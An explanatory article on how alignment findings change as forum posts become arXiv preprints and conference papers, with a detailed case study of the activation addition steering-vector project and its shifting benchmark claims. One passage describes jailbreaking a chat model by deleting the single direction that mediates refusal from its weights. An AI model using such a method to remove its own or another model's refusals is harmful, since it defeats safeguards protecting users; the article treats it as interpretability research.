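# How claims change when forum posts become arXiv papers and conference submissions

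## The path from forum post to preprint to conference paper

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Unusually for a research field, much of its work appears first as posts on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI, or on the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site for alignment research. Some of those posts later become papers on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers can share papers without waiting for formal review. Some of the papers then go to a machine learning conference, where anonymous reviewers help decide whether to accept them.

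A finding that goes from forum post to preprint to conference paper may end up in three or more write-ups, which are written for different readers under different rules and don't always make the same claim. Authors add comparisons, replace the headline finding, or cut the speculation that made the post interesting. Anyone citing the work has to choose a version, which is easier if they know roughly how each one came about.

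### The documents and who checks them

A *research post* is a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum that reports research. The authors decide when it is ready, nobody has to review the research beforehand, and most of the checking happens afterwards in the comments. Many research posts open with an *epistemic status*, a note on how confident the author is in all or part of the post.

An *announcement post* can look much like a post that preceded the paper, but it comes after the paper and summarises it. Readers comparing versions risk confusing the two. They can learn from an announcement post how the authors chose to present a finished paper, but not what they believed before they wrote it.

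A *preprint* is a paper that its authors make public, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. Authors can revise it, and arXiv keeps the original and each revision as separate, dated *arXiv versions* (v1, v2 and so on) that anyone can open. After announcing a paper, arXiv will consider an author's request to remove it only if the submitter had no legal right to post it.

Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning. Authors send in an anonymised *submission*, reviewers write reports on it, and the authors answer in a *rebuttal*, often with new experiments. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors submit a final *camera-ready version*. Much of this exchange takes place on the website OpenReview. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest of these conferences, requires every author and reviewer to keep an up-to-date OpenReview profile so that it can detect conflicts of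 interest. A *workshop paper* is a shorter and often more tentative piece for a small meeting attached to a conference. Reviewers usually read it less closely, and most workshops let authors submit the same work to a main conference later.

| Document | Who checks it before it appears | Usual wait once the text is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Research post | Nobody, unless the authors ask colleagues | Minutes |
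| Announcement post | Nobody, though the paper behind it may have had reviewers | Minutes |
| Preprint | arXiv's volunteer moderators, for topic, form and basic quality | Days, sometimes weeks |
| Workshop paper | A few reviewers, lightly | One or two months |
| Conference paper | Several reviewers and a senior reviewer who weighs their reports | Four or five months to a decision |

### One project from first notes to acceptance

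Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind works on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside neural networks. He is also a mentor at MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors for a few months of research. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he divides a project into exploring, understanding and distilling, and the documents it produces roughly follow those stages.

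Suppose two MATS scholars start exploring in January. Their first notes, written for themselves and their mentor, contain plots, dead ends, and a surprising result on one small model. By March they understand the result well enough to write a research post, where they can say which parts surprised them and guess what the finding would mean for much larger models. A commenter suggests a duller explanation, so they run another check. In April they start on the paper, and in May they submit it to NeurIPS and put a preprint on arXiv.

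After submitting, authors wait months for a decision. For 2026, NeurIPS scheduled reviewing for 29 May to 25 June, emergency reviews for 6 to 13 July, and the first assessments by area chairs, the senior reviewers, for 13 to 22 July. Authors see the reports and write their rebuttal only after that. Decisions normally come in September, and the conference meets around December. A team therefore needs about nine months to get from first notes to acceptance if everything goes well. But the big conferences reject most submissions, and a rejected team usually revises the paper for the next deadline. By the time the camera-ready version exists, the models in the original experiments may be more than a year old.

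Staff at AI companies often write the paper first, get internal approval, and then release the preprint, a company blog post and an announcement post on the same day. In that case, there may be no public record of the early version.

Results can also change before anyone outside the project requests changes. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda (2025) tells authors to re-verify their evidence before they start writing, ideally for every experiment worth mentioning and for at least three quarters of them. He also tells them to rebuild the critical experiments in a different way where they can. Some of the differences between a post's numbers and a preprint's will come from these checks.

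### Four points of comparison

Readers can compare a post with a paper by looking at the main claim, its scope, its strength and the evidence for it. The *main claim* is the finding that the title and abstract emphasize. Its *scope* is the models, tasks and conditions to which the authors say it applies. Its *strength* is how certain and how large the authors say the finding is, on a scale from "suggests" through "shows" to "best known result".

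One of Nanda's own projects shows why the main claim needs its own line. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Inside such a model, text becomes long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern in those numbers that a researcher can measure, strengthen or delete. Nanda describes the key result as the finding that a single direction mediates refusal. The team could also "jailbreak" the model, or get it to stop refusing, by deleting that direction from its weights. Either result could have led the paper without changing the experiments. But researchers already knew that they could easily jailbreak a model by training it a little further, so a paper announcing a new jailbreak would have looked minor, even though doing it with so little effort using interpretability tools was new.

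Nanda sorts claims into types that are useful for the next two questions:

- existence proofs ("at least one example of X");
- systematic claims ("X is common across many contexts");
- narrow claims ("X is the best method in situations V and W");
- hedged claims ("there is suggestive evidence for X");
- guarantees ("X is always true").

The first three differ mainly in scope, and the fourth is about strength. A guarantee has the widest scope and the greatest strength. Scope and strength can move in opposite directions between versions. An author who changes "this probably happens in most language models" to "this happens in the two models tested" has narrowed the scope and raised the strength, so there is no good answer to whether the paper is "more cautious" than the post overall.

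Evidence in this field comes mostly from experiments, and papers that started as posts often include baselines and ablations. A *baseline* is another method, or no method at all, measured on the same task for comparison. An *ablation* removes one part of a model or method to see what depends on it. If a new technique makes three changes to standard practice and a paper tests them only together, nobody can tell which changes produced the result.

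Baselines affect the claim as well as the evidence. Nanda points out that "decent" results for a method support only the weak claim that it works at all. Whether anyone should use it depends on how it compares with well-tuned alternatives, and researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own technique than its rivals. So a post without baselines and a paper with them may make different claims even where their wording is identical.

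A prediction that authors wrote down before running an experiment is stronger evidence than an explanation they found afterwards, and Nanda asks authors to keep track of which is which. A research post written halfway through a project can be more informative about this than the final paper, because it is dated and often describes the work in the order it happened. Papers usually state the claim first and then present the experiments that support it.

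### Cutting a project down to a few claims

Authors make the first cuts. Nanda's central advice is that a paper should present one to three specific, novel claims that fit a common theme, and that everything else should support them. He reasons that many people see the title, some read the abstract, fewer read the introduction, and hardly anyone reads the whole paper. Readers will therefore remember a few sentences at most, and authors should choose those sentences rather than leave them to chance. Nanda accepts that this means dropping a lot of material or moving it to appendices, which in his experience almost nobody reads.

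A research post is under no pressure to focus on one main claim. It can hold several loosely related observations and a list of open questions, and forum readers often like it better for that. This is probably the main reason a paper's main claim can differ from that of the post it came from. Even if the authors haven't changed their minds, they may have built the paper around the observation with the best evidence.

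Asking researchers to find a good story in messy results can tempt them to ignore the results that don't fit, as Nanda acknowledges. He recommends that they attack their own case, discuss the limitations at length, and show randomly chosen examples alongside the striking ones. Readers can only partly tell whether a paper's authors did this, but if there is an earlier post, they can check it for results that the paper left out.

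### What arXiv's moderators let through

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their fields. They look at whether a paper is on topic, original and of interest to researchers, and whether it has the form of a scholarly article, down to the references and a reasonably neutral tone. They give authors no feedback, and arXiv is explicit that moderation is not peer review. A preprint's presence on arXiv is therefore weak evidence that its claims are true. It is rather better evidence that the authors took the jokes out.

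According to its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv typically refuses opinion pieces, proposals for future research, course projects, undergraduate research and very short work. Articles should be complete final drafts. A research post often combines a result, an opinion and a proposal, and only the result makes an arXiv paper by itself.

Presentation can matter as much as content. arXiv twice rejected a well-regarded write-up of research on grokking, a sudden late improvement in a network's performance, the first time on the grounds that it was a blog post. It also rejected a PDF of a long series of posts on brain-like AI without saying why. Its author thought of several possible reasons, including the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, and the odd mix of disciplines. By contrast, a researcher with 28 papers on the site reported never having had a problem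 and needing less than 15 minutes per submission. Getting a paper accepted seems to be much harder for people who haven't yet learned what an arXiv paper looks like, including many forum authors.

It has also become narrower for everyone over the past year or so, because of a flood of papers that authors wrote with AI. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's own figures: 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Gault (2026) traces arXiv's successive responses, and for a computer science author they now add up to the following:

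- Review articles and position papers need proof of successful peer review first (since October 2025).
- New authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author. An academic email address used to be enough (since January 2026).
- Authors who submit AI "slop" face a one-year ban (announced in May 2026).
- Each author may submit two new papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time (since October 2026).

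Separately, arXiv limits authors to one replacement a week once a paper has reached its fifth version. Few projects will run into that.

Boboris describes the monthly cap as a stopgap while arXiv works out better tools and procedures. The cap had no visible effect on the total at first. arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that the load can delay good papers by days or weeks. The cap won't affect a MATS scholar with one paper, but a delay of weeks could matter if another group is about to publish something similar.

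The rule on position papers has larger consequences for alignment. arXiv's notice, *Attention Authors* (2025), requires review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review at a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv. 404 Media reported that arXiv described this more as stricter enforcement of old rules than as a new policy. Moderators never had to accept such papers, but they used to accept some when the topic was of academic interest and the author was known. Now they were getting hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

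Alignment researchers write many papers with no experiment or theorem, such as arguments about how an advanced AI might come to deceive its developers, or surveys of why people work on one research agenda and not another. Forum users used to recommend sending such pieces to arXiv's Computers and Society section. But that section is part of computer science, so arXiv's rule on position papers covers it. If a moderator reads the piece as a position paper, a journal or conference has to accept it before it can go on arXiv, which reverses the usual order.

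### What the conferences ask for

None of the main conferences expects its submissions to be secret. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) lets authors keep their papers on arXiv during review. Its review is double blind, so authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names, but its 2027 rules state that related arXiv papers by the same authors don't break anonymity. Authors must cite these papers in the third person, as if someone else had written them. ICLR's *A more open process*, which describes the conference's separate track for reviewed blog posts, says it is overwhelmingly common in machine learning for reviewers to score papers that are already on arXiv.

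The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) told its 2026 authors to explain in the text how a submission differs from their own earlier published papers when the overlap is substantial. It also told them to leave out acknowledgements and links to public code repositories.

These anonymity rules concern papers and fit research posts awkwardly. A post shows its authors' names, and a reviewer who searches for the paper's title or an unusual phrase will probably find it. Careful authors therefore have some reason to give the submission a new title and new terms. They also can't thank a commenter whose objection led to an experiment. If the camera-ready version doesn't restore the link to the post, a reader who starts from the conference paper may never learn that it exists.

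Length is the other constraint. For 2026, NeurIPS allowed nine pages including figures and would not review anything longer. Its guidance the year before said that references and technical appendices don't count towards the limit. Nine pages is not much for a project that filled a 10,000-word post, so material that doesn't directly support the main claim tends to end up in the appendix. ICLR allows nine pages at submission and ten from the rebuttal onwards, and says the extra page is for new results and discussion. The organisers therefore expect the evidence to grow during review, but they don't allow title changes in that period. An author who decides during the discussion that the title overclaims has to wait until the discussion ends to change it.

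Reviewers want to know what is new and how it compares, which can lead authors to weaken or strengthen their claims. NeurIPS's *PaperChecklist* includes a question about whether the claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope, including how far the results are likely to generalise. This encourages modest claims, at least from authors who answer honestly. The demand for novelty can have the opposite effect. Nanda complains that it rewards ambitious but shaky claims over simple and rigorous ones. Careful replications and well-run negative results expand what the field knows, yet many reviewers don't seem to regard them as novel. An author who suspects this will be tempted to describe a solid confirmation as a discovery.

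For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS treated papers that appeared online after 1 March as concurrent work, which authors didn't have to compare with. The rule applied equally to arXiv papers and published ones. Reviewers could therefore expect a submission to include a comparison with a rival preprint from February, which a research post from the previous autumn could not have included.

Two other ICLR policies affect newcomers. Under the ICLR 2027 rules, an author can be on at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, which limits teams made up entirely of beginners. ICLR also reveals the authors' names on every paper after review, including rejected ones, which is awkward for some authors but useful to anyone reconstructing a project's history.

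### What conversion costs

The best figures on how long it takes to turn a post into a paper come from a paper about why people work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. The paper started as a post on the Alignment Forum. The post's author guessed that writing it had taken less than 20 hours, and logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. A co-author estimated spending another 20 to 60 hours, which brings the time for the conversion to between 109 and 149 hours. The co-author put the total close to 150 and was somewhat surprised by it.

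The original 20 hours exclude most of the reading and thinking, which took place during a related modelling project, so the comparison is less dramatic than it looks. The co-author thought that the additional writing, figures and citations were substantive improvements, but that the more scholarly style and the struggle with margins and diagram software were not. These hours date from around 2022. AI tools can now do most of the formatting, so the work the co-author found worthless has presumably also become the quickest to do.

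The same co-author gave rougher estimates for two other projects. The first was a paper classifying the variants of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Conversion took about 100 hours among several people, including time spent extending the paper to cover points where the co-author disagreed with the original post. Other papers cited it 7 times in its first year and about 50 times after that. The second was a report on a modelling project that took at least 1,000 hours and perhaps 3,000. For that report, the authors skipped academic typesetting, used screenshots for the diagrams and paid an editor a couple of thousand dollars, for what was probably a few dozen hours of work. The effort of conversion seems to depend little on the size of the research and more on how far the existing text is from a paper and how much the authors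 want to change.

Not every post should become a paper. One machine learning researcher proposed a rule of thumb that anything that took less than 300 hours to create probably doesn't belong on arXiv. The Goodhart post took well under that in direct work, though it drew on a lot of earlier thinking. The co-author of all three papers regretted a fourth, which was poorly researched and turned out to be obsolete before it went up.

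### The dispute over whether to bother

A machine learning academic who works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) once posted on LessWrong a stylised record of conversations with alignment researchers outside academia. The academic urges the researchers to publish in machine learning venues, and they answer that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. The academic replies that people they don't know may have useful expertise, and that the wider field is starting to take the risks seriously. The researchers concede the point but say they don't know how to write such papers and nobody has the time to learn. The academic concludes that the researchers have an incentive problem and that funders should make their grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and judge. The academic also suggests, more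 cynically, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to go through them and nobody more skilled comes along to show that they were wrong.

The most developed reply came from a safety researcher whose own work draws on neuroscience. The researcher argued that writing conference papers takes time away from research, and that whether this is worthwhile depends on the person and the project. A general push from funders would make sense only if nearly everyone were erring in the same direction, which the researcher doubted. For some people, getting results into a conference might cut the research they do and share with colleagues by half or more, and it might distort their choice of topic. Academics already complain that their colleagues chase fashionable subjects and oversell results to get published. A blog post without in-group jargon can reach machine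 learning researchers in a fraction of the time, and an arXiv preprint is enough for anyone who wants a respectable, citable document. The researcher also reached academics by emailing neuroscientists directly about their papers, and sometimes heard back that nobody outside the author's own circle and the referees had ever read the paper so closely.

The co-author from the 150-hour project agreed with the academic, but gave a better argument than the one about moats. Publication is a public good, because the author does the work and other people get most of the benefit. Authors who weigh only their own effort and benefit will therefore publish too little, even if each of them calculates correctly. The neuroscience-minded researcher could reply that the estimate had been about the benefit to the field all along. The co-author's second point is harder to answer. Researchers can easily believe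 they are making progress while doing work that a reviewer would quickly dismiss as a duplicate of something they have never heard of. They can't detect this mistake themselves, and few make up for the lack of reviewers by writing to strangers.

Other readers disagreed about which format is clearer. Some thought the forums already had the better system, with experts arguing in public within days instead of in private over months. Others, who worked in machine learning, said they and their colleagues found the posts harder to read than papers. One had shown some posts to machine learning researchers, who said they couldn't even call the ideas wrong because the ideas weren't tied closely enough to code or mathematics.

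Much of the disagreement is empirical. It depends on how much reviewers improve a paper, which researchers have tried to measure, and on whether outsiders use the work once they can find it, for which a few citation counts are weak evidence. The public-good argument seems right, but it supports making work readable and easy to find more than it supports conference review in particular. Both the neuroscience-minded researcher and the co-author were happy with the compromise of putting a proper paper on arXiv and stopping there. That option is still open for experimental work, but it has mostly been closed to conceptual essays in computer science since October 2025, because authors can no longer count on arXiv to accept them without peer review.

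## Baselines and benchmarks added: the activation addition project

A research post can persuade readers with a few examples of what a language model wrote before and after the authors intervened on it, and anyone who doubts the change can run the code. Conference reviewers want more evidence, because a striking pair of samples can have several mundane explanations. Many of the experiments that authors add when turning a post into a paper are meant to rule those out.

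### What the added checks are for

Suppose a team claims that it can make a model write more cheerfully. To test this, it needs to run the unmodified model on the same prompts. If 40% of the altered model's replies are cheerful, that could be a large increase or no increase, depending on whether the unmodified model's rate is 5% or 40%.

The other baseline is a *rival method*, which here might be as simple as prompting the model to be cheerful. This comparison is easy to get wrong because the team has to test both methods on the same model, with the same prompts and scoring. Otherwise, it may credit its method with a difference between two models.

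Altering a model can also damage it. For example, a model made more cheerful might reply "wonderful!" to everything, which would make it useless. In a *capability test*, the team gives the altered model an unrelated task, such as answering factual questions, and checks whether its performance drops. The team uses fluency measures to check whether the text itself has got worse.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. An author who asks thirty times can get a cheerful reply from almost any model. *Repeated sampling*, which means counting successes over hundreds of replies, guards against luck and selective reporting. Repeating the whole experiment also shows how much the average varies by chance, which matters when two methods have similar results.

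A post can omit most of this if its authors claim only that something is possible, since one genuine example is enough for what Nanda calls an existence proof. But claims that a method works reliably, does no harm, and beats the alternatives each need a different check, and the activation addition team later made all three.

### How activation addition works

The lists of numbers inside a language model are its *activations*, with one list per token (a word or piece of a word) at each of the layers that process the text in turn. GPT-2-XL, the 2019 OpenAI model on which the project began, has 48 layers and 1,600 such numbers per token. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, alter these numbers while the model writes and leave its weights alone:

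1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The difference is the *steering vector*.
4. Multiply the vector by a coefficient that sets how hard to push.
5. Run the model on the user's own prompt as far as the chosen layer, add the scaled vector to the activations there, beginning at the first token, and let the model carry on.

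In symbols, the new activations are

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,(\mathbf{h}_{+} - \mathbf{h}_{-})$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ comes from the user's prompt, $\mathbf{h}_{+}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{-}$ come from the contrasting pair, and $c$ is the coefficient. Other researchers had already steered language models by adding vectors, but they had found the vectors by optimisation, a computer search through many small adjustments. Turner's team got theirs by subtraction, which takes seconds. Someone still has to pick the layer and the coefficient, and the team does this by trying out a range of both.

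Unmodified GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love-minus-hate vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

### The samples of May 2023

The team's first post, in May 2023, centered on examples of how adding vectors changed the model's output. A vector made by subtracting "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" led the model to send tourists to the Vatican. Another led it to bring up weddings in unrelated conversations.

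The authors were unusually open about how they chose their samples. Most were the best of three, but they chose the opening pair, about hate and beauty, from thirty because they wanted a dramatic reversal without swearing. They also included failures. They spent an hour trying to find a vector that made the model speak French and didn't find one, and their attempt to make it scream after every mention of a goose produced gibberish. They concluded that the technique often works really well, but definitely not always.

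Version 4 of the preprint still has that opening pair from the post in its first table. It describes its illustrative completions as the product of "one run of top-3 sampling", a description from which a reader wouldn't guess the figure of thirty.

The post did include some systematic tests. To see whether any disturbance would do, the researchers added random vectors of the same size as a working one, and the model's text hardly changed. They also measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They had GPT-4 write essays on the wedding and shipping industries, split these into sentences, and divided GPT-2-XL's perplexity with the "weddings" vector by its perplexity without it. The ratio was 0.875 for sentences about weddings and 0.994 for the others, so the model had become better at predicting text about weddings and no worse at predicting the rest.

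The post also compared the vector with a simple form of prompting. When the team put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead of using the vector, the ratios were 0.890 and 1.132, so the extra word helped about as much as the vector on text about weddings but did real harm on other text. The team pointed out that a sensible person would instead write "talk about weddings a lot". The comparison tested whether adding the vector amounts to adding an extra word. It is decent evidence that it doesn't, but it doesn't show whether steering works better than a good prompt.

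Commenters did some of the reviewing. One reader doubted that the vector needed the "minus Hate" half and ran a blind trial. The plain "Love" vector produced the more loving text 15 times and the paired vector 12 times, and their outputs were equally coherent. Turner replied that pairing had worked better early in testing but had no experiment to cite. The later paper's appendix still describes "Love" alone as ineffective compared with the pair, based on one example at a different layer and strength. Another reader got vaguely French text out of a smaller GPT-2 by adding 56 vectors at once, but also found that the model couldn't speak French to begin with. A third suggested subtracting a "violence" vector to see whether it beat an earlier project that had used training to stop a model from describing injuries. A member of a reading group at DeepMind reported that people there were confused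 about why the work wasn't on arXiv, and Turner answered that a paper was on its way.

### The first preprint

arXiv v1 followed in August 2023, with an announcement post. Gavin Leech, then at the University of Bristol, had joined as technical writer, and Monte MacDiarmid had run additional experiments. According to the announcement, these went beyond the striking samples by using standardised benchmarks.

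For the perplexity test, the team replaced GPT-4's essays with OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. It sampled 300,000 documents, half of them containing words like "bride" or "honeymoon", and found that the wedding vector helped more on documents that were more closely related to weddings. This is a better test because web pages vary more in style than GPT-4's rather uniform essays. The formula for the ratio has a misplaced minus sign that would make every result negative. The error appears in the announcement and remains in v4, though it presumably affected only the write-up.

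The capability test used ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 sentences with a missing word, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the missing word is "water". The team checked how often the model's top guesses included the right word and found that adding the wedding vector made a negligible difference.

The team generated 200 completions at each layer and counted those with at least one wedding word. At the best layer, over 90% had one, against about 2% without steering. That gap is too large to be luck, but it comes from one vector and one prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", which the team had originally picked to give the model a chance to mention weddings. In a later, broader test, they tried many topics, generated 1,000 completions for each and had another AI model judge whether the text was on topic. Steering raised the share of on-topic completions by between 5% and 25%.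 The two tests used different prompts and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but someone who wants to steer towards an arbitrary topic should probably expect a result closer to the second.

The capability result also covers less than it seems to. The wedding vector had a coefficient of 1, which was mild for this project. In the post, Turner and colleagues wrote that coefficients above 3 started to degrade the model at the layer they examined, and that some of their own demonstrations, with coefficients up to 15, probably did so. The ConceptNet test is good evidence that a mild vector leaves factual knowledge intact, but the v1 conclusion makes the broader claim that Turner and colleagues "showed that overall factual performance is preserved".

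V1 also concludes that steering "scales very well with model size", a claim about running time. The percentage increase from steering stayed flat or fell as models grew from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. This doesn't show whether steering is as effective on larger models, and v1 leaves other models to future work.

The team also changed the technique's name from "algebraic value editing" to "activation addition", which describes what the researchers do. The old name assumed the most ambitious interpretation, that the technique edits a model's values. A commenter on the first post objected that it was pretentious, since nobody knows what those values are. Turner had already started to phase the name out for that reason, and the announcement drops it as too "theory-laden".

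Elsewhere, the paper's claims are less cautious than the post's. In May, the authors thought steering might let people choose which of a model's goals are active, but warned that it might only allow cute and fairly unimportant changes of style. In v1's discussion section, they keep the hope, marked as speculation, but drop the warning and add that the approach could enable safety progress at very little cost.

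### From control to state of the art

The main claim in v1 is that activation addition gives control over high-level properties of a model's output, such as topic and sentiment, while preserving performance on other tasks. The claim that it outperforms other methods came only with the next round of experiments, which used newer models and proper baselines.

| Version | Models | Main claim about performance |
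|---|---|---|
| Post, May 2023 | GPT-2-XL | Often works really well, but not always |
| v1, August 2023 | GPT-2-XL for the steering tests | Control over topic, sentiment and style, with other abilities preserved |
| v4, mid-2024 | Adds GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA-3 | State of the art in the abstract, "competitive results on sentiment control" in the list of contributions |
| v5, October 2024 | Includes OPT and LLaMA-3 | State of the art at reducing toxicity and at turning negative sentiment positive |
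| Text for ICLR 2025 | Mainly LLaMA-3.1-8B | "does not achieve SOTA" |

The abstract of the fourth version describes the method as the best available on two tasks, but the end of the introduction describes it as competitive on one of them. The fifth version uses the stronger wording.

In the toxicity test, models continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Google's Perspective API scores each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. The team drew 1,000 prompts at random, repeated this five times and tested whether its method beat the best competing method by more than chance would explain. In the sentiment test, models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and another model judges whether they succeeded.

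These are the toxicity figures in v5:

| | Unsteered | With activation addition |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | .134 | .112 |
| LLaMA-3 | .114 | .108 |

The best competing method in the comparison scored .122. Steering cut toxicity by about 16% in OPT and about 5% in the newer LLaMA-3, so it works on both models, though the effect on LLaMA-3 is small. The comparison with the unmodified model is sound.

The ranking is weaker, because the team took some of the rivals' figures from other papers, which had used different models and sampling settings. Unsteered LLaMA-3 has a toxicity score of .114, which is already better than the best rival's. Moving from OPT to LLaMA-3 lowers toxicity by .020, twice activation addition's lead of .010 over that rival. A difference in models could therefore easily determine which method ranks first. Significance tests don't rule this out, because they only deal with chance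 variation between samples.

The claim also depends on which methods are compared. Another method had a reported toxicity of 0.043, far below everything else in the table. The team set it aside because they couldn't reproduce the result and because its text was too disfluent. Both reasons are fair, since incoherent text can score low on toxicity. But "state of the art" then means the best among methods that the team could reproduce and whose text they found acceptable, and that qualification is hard to fit into an abstract.

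The baselines don't include finetuning, meaning further training on examples of the desired behaviour. The v4 abstract presents activation addition as needing far less computing and effort than finetuning or RLHF (training on people's ratings of a model's answers). That is surely true, but the tables don't show how much control a user gives up in exchange. In May 2023, a commenter had pointed the team to a paper with a finetuning comparison on toxic text. Turner replied that the paper's technique, which edits weights, wasn't very similar to theirs.

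In v5, the paper also added speculation about an "elicitation overhang", the gap between what a model can do and what people know how to get out of it. The paper notes that a prompt to think "step-by-step" greatly improves a model's scores on many tests without teaching it anything, so abilities can clearly go unused. It then gives the hypothetical example of a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model may have the machinery for eloquent mathematics, but because it has never seen any, perhaps no prompt will produce it, while adding vectors for eloquence and mathematics might.

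The argument is appealing and develops a hope in the original post that steering could reach properties that prompts can't, but the experiments don't test it. A user can request politeness, good cheer or weddings in a prompt, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't examine the effect on reasoning. The step-by-step example, if anything, favours prompting. By the usual account of how posts become papers, speculation like this should have appeared in the post but not in the fifth version of the preprint. Here a general motivation helped present the method as the start of a field, and the title changed to match, from "Steering Language Models Without Optimization" to "Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering".

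### Every method on one model

The team submitted the work to ICLR 2025. A co-author's website has the text of the conference version, still under the project's old name, *Activation Addition*. It describes the state-of-the-art result as one that "initially" seemed to hold, so it is evidently later than v5. The team now runs all the methods on one model, uses 2,000 prompts instead of 1,000 in the toxicity test, and adds a second dataset from /pol/, a notoriously abusive message board.

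| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency, /pol/ | Positive turned negative | Negative turned positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | .127 | .323 | 19.3 | .207 | .200 |
| Activation addition | .101 | .305 | 48.0 | .395 | .349 |
| Prompting | – | – | – | .265 | .246 |
| SelfDebias | .123 | .299 | 22.8 | .275 | .236 |
| FUDGE | .103 | .269 | 20.5 | .367 | .302 |
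| PreADD | .099 | .234 | 19.3 | .420 | .339 |
| LMA | .104 | .232 | 17.9 | .423 | .378 |
| LMA with classifier | .090 | .205 | 18.7 | .471 | .459 |

Lower values are better in the first three numeric columns, and higher values are better in the last two. SelfDebias, FUDGE, PreADD and LMA (language model arithmetic) all adjust the model's next-word probabilities without changing its internal activations.

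On RealToxicityPrompts, activation addition ranks third of six, nearly tied with three other methods. It still removes a fifth of the toxicity, so the effect reported in v5 holds, but it no longer ranks first. On /pol/ it ranks last, removing 6% of the toxicity compared with 37% for the best method, and its text is two and a half times as disfluent as the unsteered model's. The team had excluded the method that scored 0.043 partly because its text was disfluent. On sentiment, activation addition ranks in the middle, well ahead of prompting, but again with a marked loss of fluency.

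The abstract changed accordingly, from describing activation addition as "preserving" performance on other tasks to "sometimes preserving" it. The ConceptNet result had not changed, so "sometimes" probably reflects the fluency scores. The abstract also states outright that the method doesn't achieve the state of the art, which few abstracts do.

The team gives two reasons for the retreat: stronger methods have come out since, and the /pol/ results show that the advantage doesn't carry over between datasets. The second reason is right, but the first is only partly right. LMA is newer than v1, but it came out in November 2023, almost a year before v5. FUDGE dates from 2021 and PreADD from July 2023, and both beat activation addition on /pol/. The larger change seems to be that the team now tested every method on the same model.

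It isn't clear whether reviewers asked for this, though a common test would be an obvious request. Leech's entry for Turner and colleagues' paper links to the submission's OpenReview record but classes the work as a preprint, which suggests that the conference didn't accept it. The entry also logs 190 hours of contribution, apparently Leech's own. That is more than the whole conversion of the agent foundations post took, and it produced a much larger set of experiments.

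A reader who finds the paper through its arXiv abstract at v5 will therefore come away with a claim that its authors have withdrawn. The May 2023 post has held up better than the preprint on this point because it contains no benchmark ranking.

### How steering vectors have fared since

Other researchers have mostly moved on from single pairs of prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, average the difference in activations over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers. Any two prompts also differ in unintended ways, and averaging should cancel most of those differences. They add the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tested the method on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, and reported that it significantly changed the model's behaviour, worked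 on top of finetuning and system prompts (standing instructions to a model), and only slightly reduced its general ability.

Independent tests gave less favourable results. Tan and colleagues, in a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2024, found that the effect of contrastive activation addition varied greatly from one input to the next. Many behaviours were hard to steer at every layer and strength they tried, and for some the vector pushed the model the wrong way. Pres and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers were testing steering under conditions that made it look more effective, using multiple-choice questions instead of free writing and no meaningful baselines. When they corrected for this, contrastive activation addition affected a variety of behaviours less than earlier work had reported. Another group estimated that steering could worsen a model's answers to complex questions as much as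 halving its training compute would.

Hao (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that steering is reliable only in contexts like those that supplied the vector, and that it worsens perplexity overall. Vectors improve with more examples up to about 80, after which the gains shrink, so activation addition could get much better vectors by using more than a single pair. Steering harmed larger models less, which gives some support to the early hope that the method would scale. Tan's group was more optimistic about new contexts, finding that vectors tended to work there if they had worked in the original one. Both findings can be true if few vectors work well to begin with. A vector that does badly in a small trial in contexts like its original one is probably not worth pursuing.

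Turner's team never compared activation addition with finetuning. Wu, Arora and colleagues made that comparison in *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark that runs the same tests on prompting, finetuning and a range of interpretability-based methods. Prompting steered models best, followed by finetuning. Methods that work on activations did better at detecting whether a concept is present in a text, and the simple method of subtracting one average from another was among the strongest at this task.

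This seems to contradict the ICLR table, in which activation addition easily beats prompting at changing sentiment. The most likely explanation is the choice of model. The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B has not been trained to follow instructions, so a prompt asking for a cheerful review is just more text for it to continue. The benchmark is a better guide for most people, because they use models that follow instructions.

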